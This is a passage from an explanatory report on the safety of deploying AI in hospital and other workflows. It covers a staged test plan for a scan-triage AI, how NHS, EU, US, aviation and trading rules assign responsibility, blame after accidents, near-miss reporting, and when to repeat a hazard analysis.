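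Trials with planted errors exaggerate harm if someone treats their results as a forecast. Planted errors show how often people miss an error once it occurs, and a silent trial shows how often errors occur. To forecast harm, the hospital has to multiply the two rates. If the AI misses 6 of every 100 bleeds and radiologists read half of those scans too late, 3 of every 100 patients with bleeds will wait too long because of the AI.

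Planted errors can also make a workflow look safer than it is, because people who have just seen the AI make three mistakes in ten cases are more alert than people who have seen none for a month. Testers can limit this problem by hiding a few errors among many correct results, but this makes the test much longer. If 5% of the cases contain an error, a test with 60 errors needs 1,200 cases.

### A test plan for the scan queue

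Suppose the invented hospital has made the fixes that its hazard analysis recommended, including the four-hour maximum wait and the block on blood thinners. The hospital could test the result in four stages. The numbers in these stages are examples, and the hospital's doctors should agree on their own numbers before the first stage begins.

| Stage | What the hospital does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
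| Walkthrough, one afternoon | Radiologists, ward staff, a technician and the manager discuss three imaginary accidents: a missed bleed on a Saturday night, a flag lost in the transfer to the outside company, and a call to the wrong ward | For each accident, the group can say who would notice, what would alert them and what they could do within four hours |
| Silent trial, eight weeks | The AI examines every scan, but nobody sees its flags. The hospital also records how long scans wait now | The AI catches at least 90% of bleeds, including at night and at weekends, and flags no more than two scans an hour on the busiest shift |
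| Simulation, about 15 shifts | Radiologists read 1,200 old scans at the pace of a busy night, with handovers and an hour without the AI. Testers remove the flags from 60 scans that show bleeds | Radiologists read all 60 within four hours and find at least as many of the bleeds as colleagues without the AI |
| Staged release, four weeks each for weekdays, nights and weekends | Staff use the AI, and the manager reviews the longest waits every day | No scan passes four hours, no flag disappears and no patient with an unread scan receives a blood thinner. Any of these returns the queue to order of arrival the same day |

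If radiologists read all 60 scans in time, the true share of late readings under those conditions is probably below 5%. This assumes the 60 results are independent, so the testers should spread the scans over many radiologists and shifts. They should also send flagged test scans to the outside company at night, because the simulation inside the hospital does not use that connection.

The simulation could fail because too few radiologists work at night. The hospital would then have to add staff, accept a longer limit or leave the AI switched off at night, even if the model had performed as its supplier promised. If the supplier later releases an update that flags more scans, the hospital should repeat the silent trial and the simulation, because the earlier results were based on fewer flagged scans.

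## Who has to look for these hazards, and who answers for them?

The AI's supplier could not run most of those tests for the hospital. It knows roughly how often its AI flags a scan, but not how long the hospital's queue is, and it cannot add a radiologist on a Saturday night. The hospital controls the staff and the queue but usually can't inspect the model or tell what the next update will change. The extra wait for an unflagged scan depends on information from both the supplier and the hospital, so each could do its own job properly without anyone calculating that wait.

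Most rules follow the same division. A regulator can make a supplier prove things about a product before selling it, but only the organisation that uses the product can examine its own wards or trading desks. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for clinical AI when responsibilities are not clearly allocated or consistently carried out. The law can still apply in such a vacuum. After an accident, a patient could sue the hospital, a professional body could discipline the nurse and a regulator could act against the supplier, even if nobody had the job of looking for the hazard beforehand.

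### England has a standard for each side

England's health service comes closest to covering both. Its DCB0129 standard applies to makers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Clinicians trained in digital safety, called clinical safety officers, carry out the assessments for each standard. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the maker analyses the risks and gives its findings to the organisation using the software.

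The organisation then has to do its own analysis. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025) that a maker can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each customer needs a separate DCB0160 assessment of the product's introduction, use, updates and removal. In effect, the customer must analyse its workflow. In the scan example, the hospital's assessment should cover the night transfer that dropped the AI's flags, which the maker might not have known about.

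However, organisations only have to "have regard to" the current versions of these standards, which date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 made it possible to issue standards that health organisations and their software suppliers must obey, and NHS England expects future versions to use these stronger powers. It consulted on revisions from June to September 2026, after its focus groups had found that the standards did not properly cover AI, interactions between complex systems, or monitoring after launch.

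Many organisations cannot show that they have followed the standards. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 178 of them reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among the deployments with information about safety cases, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither.

A missing document does not prove that a product is dangerous or that nobody considered its risks. The researchers seem to have reached their estimate of more than 10,000 deployments without a safety case by applying the 70.1% to all 14,747, although they could calculate full compliance for only 9,292. The average organisation had both documents for 34.7% of its products, about twice the overall rate, so the organisations with the most software tended to have the worst records.

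Lack of time is probably one reason. A follow-up by the same researchers, reported by BMJ Group in August 2026, found that NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time safety officers, many of whom did the work alongside another job. Trusts that run hospitals and similar services had an average of 107 products. If a full-time officer works 1,600 hours a year, that leaves about 19 hours for each product, less than a tenth of what Hindmarsh and colleagues estimated for one radiotherapy machine. Most products are simpler, but the 19 hours also have to cover updates and incidents.

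### Europe's duties have not started yet

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider of a "high-risk" system must manage the risks of its intended use and of foreseeable misuse. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act mentions automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight of the system to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that deployers must monitor the system and, if they find a risk, warn others and suspend its use.

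A reviewer with six hours to approve 200 outputs arguably doesn't have the necessary support, so this article could prevent some failures. But it mainly requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. It does not require a hospital to work out how the AI changes the rest of its work, so the hospital could follow every instruction while unflagged scans waited hours longer than before.

Article 27 comes closer to requiring an analysis of the workflow. Public bodies and some private firms must assess how certain AI systems will affect people's rights before first using them. The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. Deployers must also update the assessment when circumstances change, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

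However, this duty covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. It does not cover AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. So the hospital with the scan AI would probably not have to do the assessment, unless the AI counted as an emergency triage system, which Annex III includes.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them. The law firm Paul Weiss gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. Ordinary share-trading algorithms are in neither group.

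### US rules concentrate on the device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, but most of the duties fall on the maker. The maker can often get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, says this route discourages rigorous trials. Only 34 of the 1,357 cleared AI devices were linked to a registered prospective trial.

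The FDA now focuses more on monitoring and updates after a device goes on sale, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But they do not have to report near misses to the FDA, and no general FDA rule requires them to analyse how a device fits into their workflow.

Much hospital software is not a medical device. Leveson, Thomas and colleagues write in *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)* that most health software other than medical devices does not have to be designed or certified for safety in the United States. Certification covers security, privacy, usability and the exchange of data. A record system could presumably meet those requirements and still send orders to a queue that nobody watches.

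### Airlines and trading firms

Airlines have the clearest duty to examine their own workflows. US aviation rules require an airline to analyse hazards before it introduces a new system or changes an old one, and the analysis must consider people, equipment, procedures and surroundings. The airline must also have a confidential way for employees to report hazards, and an "accountable executive" who is ultimately responsible for safety. UK airlines have similar duties. These duties do not guarantee that an airline will find every hazard. TUI's staff had helped look for risks before the software upgrade and still missed the connection between titles and weights.

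Rules for automated trading mostly prescribe particular safeguards. Under the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010, US brokers must have automatic limits that block mistaken or excessive orders. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The UK's rules, which came from the EU, have required firms to test their algorithms, monitor trading in real time, be able to cancel all their orders at once and assess themselves annually.

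These rules already applied to Knight in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, and Citigroup still tested its systems only one at a time.

| Rules | Who has the duty | Is an analysis of the workflow required? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, DCB0129 | Maker | Only the use that the maker can foresee | Under review |
| England, DCB0160 | Health or care organisation | Yes | Under review, and often not documented |
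| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Partly, and mainly for Annex III uses | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US medical devices | Mostly the maker | Only the foreseeable use of the device | In force |
| Airline safety management | Airline | Yes | In force |
| US and UK automated trading | Trading firm | Partly, through required controls and reviews | In force |

### The moral crumple zone

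The person nearest an accident often becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", no matter who had the duty to look for the hazard. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a human operator who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

The 2018 death in Tempe is a well-documented example. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Yet federal investigators had found that Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one several months before the crash. That left one person with the monotonous job of watching a machine, which people do badly. The company could have checked recordings of its drivers, but rarely did.

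But the driver had some control too. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. The driver chose to look at a phone, and a rule that excused this would give other drivers less reason to watch the road. Individual responsibility also helps the people who were harmed. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, but may have nobody to ask if the blame is spread over a whole system.

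*Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports that the clinicians interviewed did not know who would be responsible if AI advice contributed to harm. They could imagine it being the clinician who accepted the advice, the hospital, the developer or the regulator. They thought AI made responsibility harder to locate but did not remove it.

One answer is to hold each party responsible for what it controls. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has proposed separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The association represents physicians, so it has an interest in sharing the liability, but the principle seems right. Under similar rules in UK banking, a senior manager can face personal penalties if the bank breaks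 a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

To judge an individual fairly, an investigator has to ask whether that person had the information, time and authority to act differently. The Tempe driver had the authority to brake and probably had enough time. The reviewer with 200 outputs to approve did not have enough time, so the manager who set that workload should answer for most of the errors that get through. European aviation rules follow a similar principle, known as "just culture", which protects staff who make honest mistakes but not those who are grossly negligent or break rules on purpose.

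### Who owns the workflow after launch?

These questions are much easier to answer if the organisation has named someone in advance. Leveson and colleagues recommend that one person have overall responsibility for safety and report directly to whoever makes decisions for the whole organisation. They reviewed accidents in many industries and found that responsibility was often badly defined or spread too widely, as with the Veterans Affairs alert rules that had no clinical owner.

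A senior person given this responsibility also needs time for it. In the English follow-up study, 11 organisations had added clinical safety to a senior leader's job, such as the chief nurse's, but the researchers point out that these leaders have the least time for it. For the scan queue, the owner would need the authority to switch the AI off and enough free hours each week to look at the longest waits.

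Many hospitals do not even check their AI's accuracy after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and 47.4% did not evaluate its accuracy.

Continuing oversight by clinicians may be rarer still. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) briefly summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, without naming the review's authors or journal. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live.

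That goes further than the evidence, because a study can leave out oversight that exists, especially if it is about how the model was developed. Twelve studies is also a small sample, and even if it were random, up to about 22% of all such studies could describe continuing oversight. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes more cautiously that oversight after deployment exists but is "incompletely specified", and that there is little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

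### Reporting near misses

An owner can act on a near miss only if somebody reports it. In August 2026 ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, expanded its confidential Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. Pennic (2026) reports in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* that health care had no central way to track these events.

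A shared network could help hospitals learn from one another. Other Cerner customers already knew about the "unknown queue", and a report to a safety organisation might have warned the first Veterans Affairs hospital about it.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people who manage quality, safety, risk or compliance at hospitals. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% (about 11 people) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure, though Pennic's article is inconsistent about whether they were unsure that errors had happened or that they had reached patients. The survey counted managers rather than errors, so it cannot show how often AI goes wrong. The new network will not show that either unless hospitals also record how often they use each tool.

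Workflow hazards may be underreported even in a reporting network designed for AI. Suppose an AI misses a bleed on a scan, and the scan waits seven hours because the AI has moved others ahead of it. A radiologist might report the missed bleed but not the wait, which looks like the result of an ordinary busy night. Hospitals would learn more if the report form also had fields for what happened to the AI's output, who was expected to act on it and how many other cases were waiting.

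*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends keeping a record of the software version, the important inputs and outputs, and the clinician's interpretation when the output affects care, so that investigators can reconstruct events. The Veterans Affairs logs that disappeared after 30 days would often be gone before anyone knew to investigate.

### When to repeat the analysis

Most recommendations for a fresh analysis concern changes to the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, for example, calls for renewed validation after any material update to a model. But a change in staffing can be just as dangerous as a model update.

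In the invented hospital, before it introduced the maximum wait, an unflagged scan with 40 ahead of it waited about 6.7 hours. Suppose the hospital cuts its staff, so that radiologists read 8 scans an hour instead of 10, while the AI still flags 4 an hour. The wait becomes 40 ÷ (8 − 4) = 10 hours, which is 50% longer. Without the AI, the same cut would have lengthened the wait from 4 hours to 5, or by 25%. The software has not changed, so a rule that applied only to software updates would not lead anyone to check the queue again.

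The airline rules handle this better than most because any change to a system, including its people and procedures, triggers a hazard analysis. A hospital could adopt the same rule and also repeat the analysis after any near miss that it did not predict. But the manager who cuts a shift may never have heard of the analysis, so the staff rota should state the minimum number of radiologists that the analysis assumed and whom to call before going below it.
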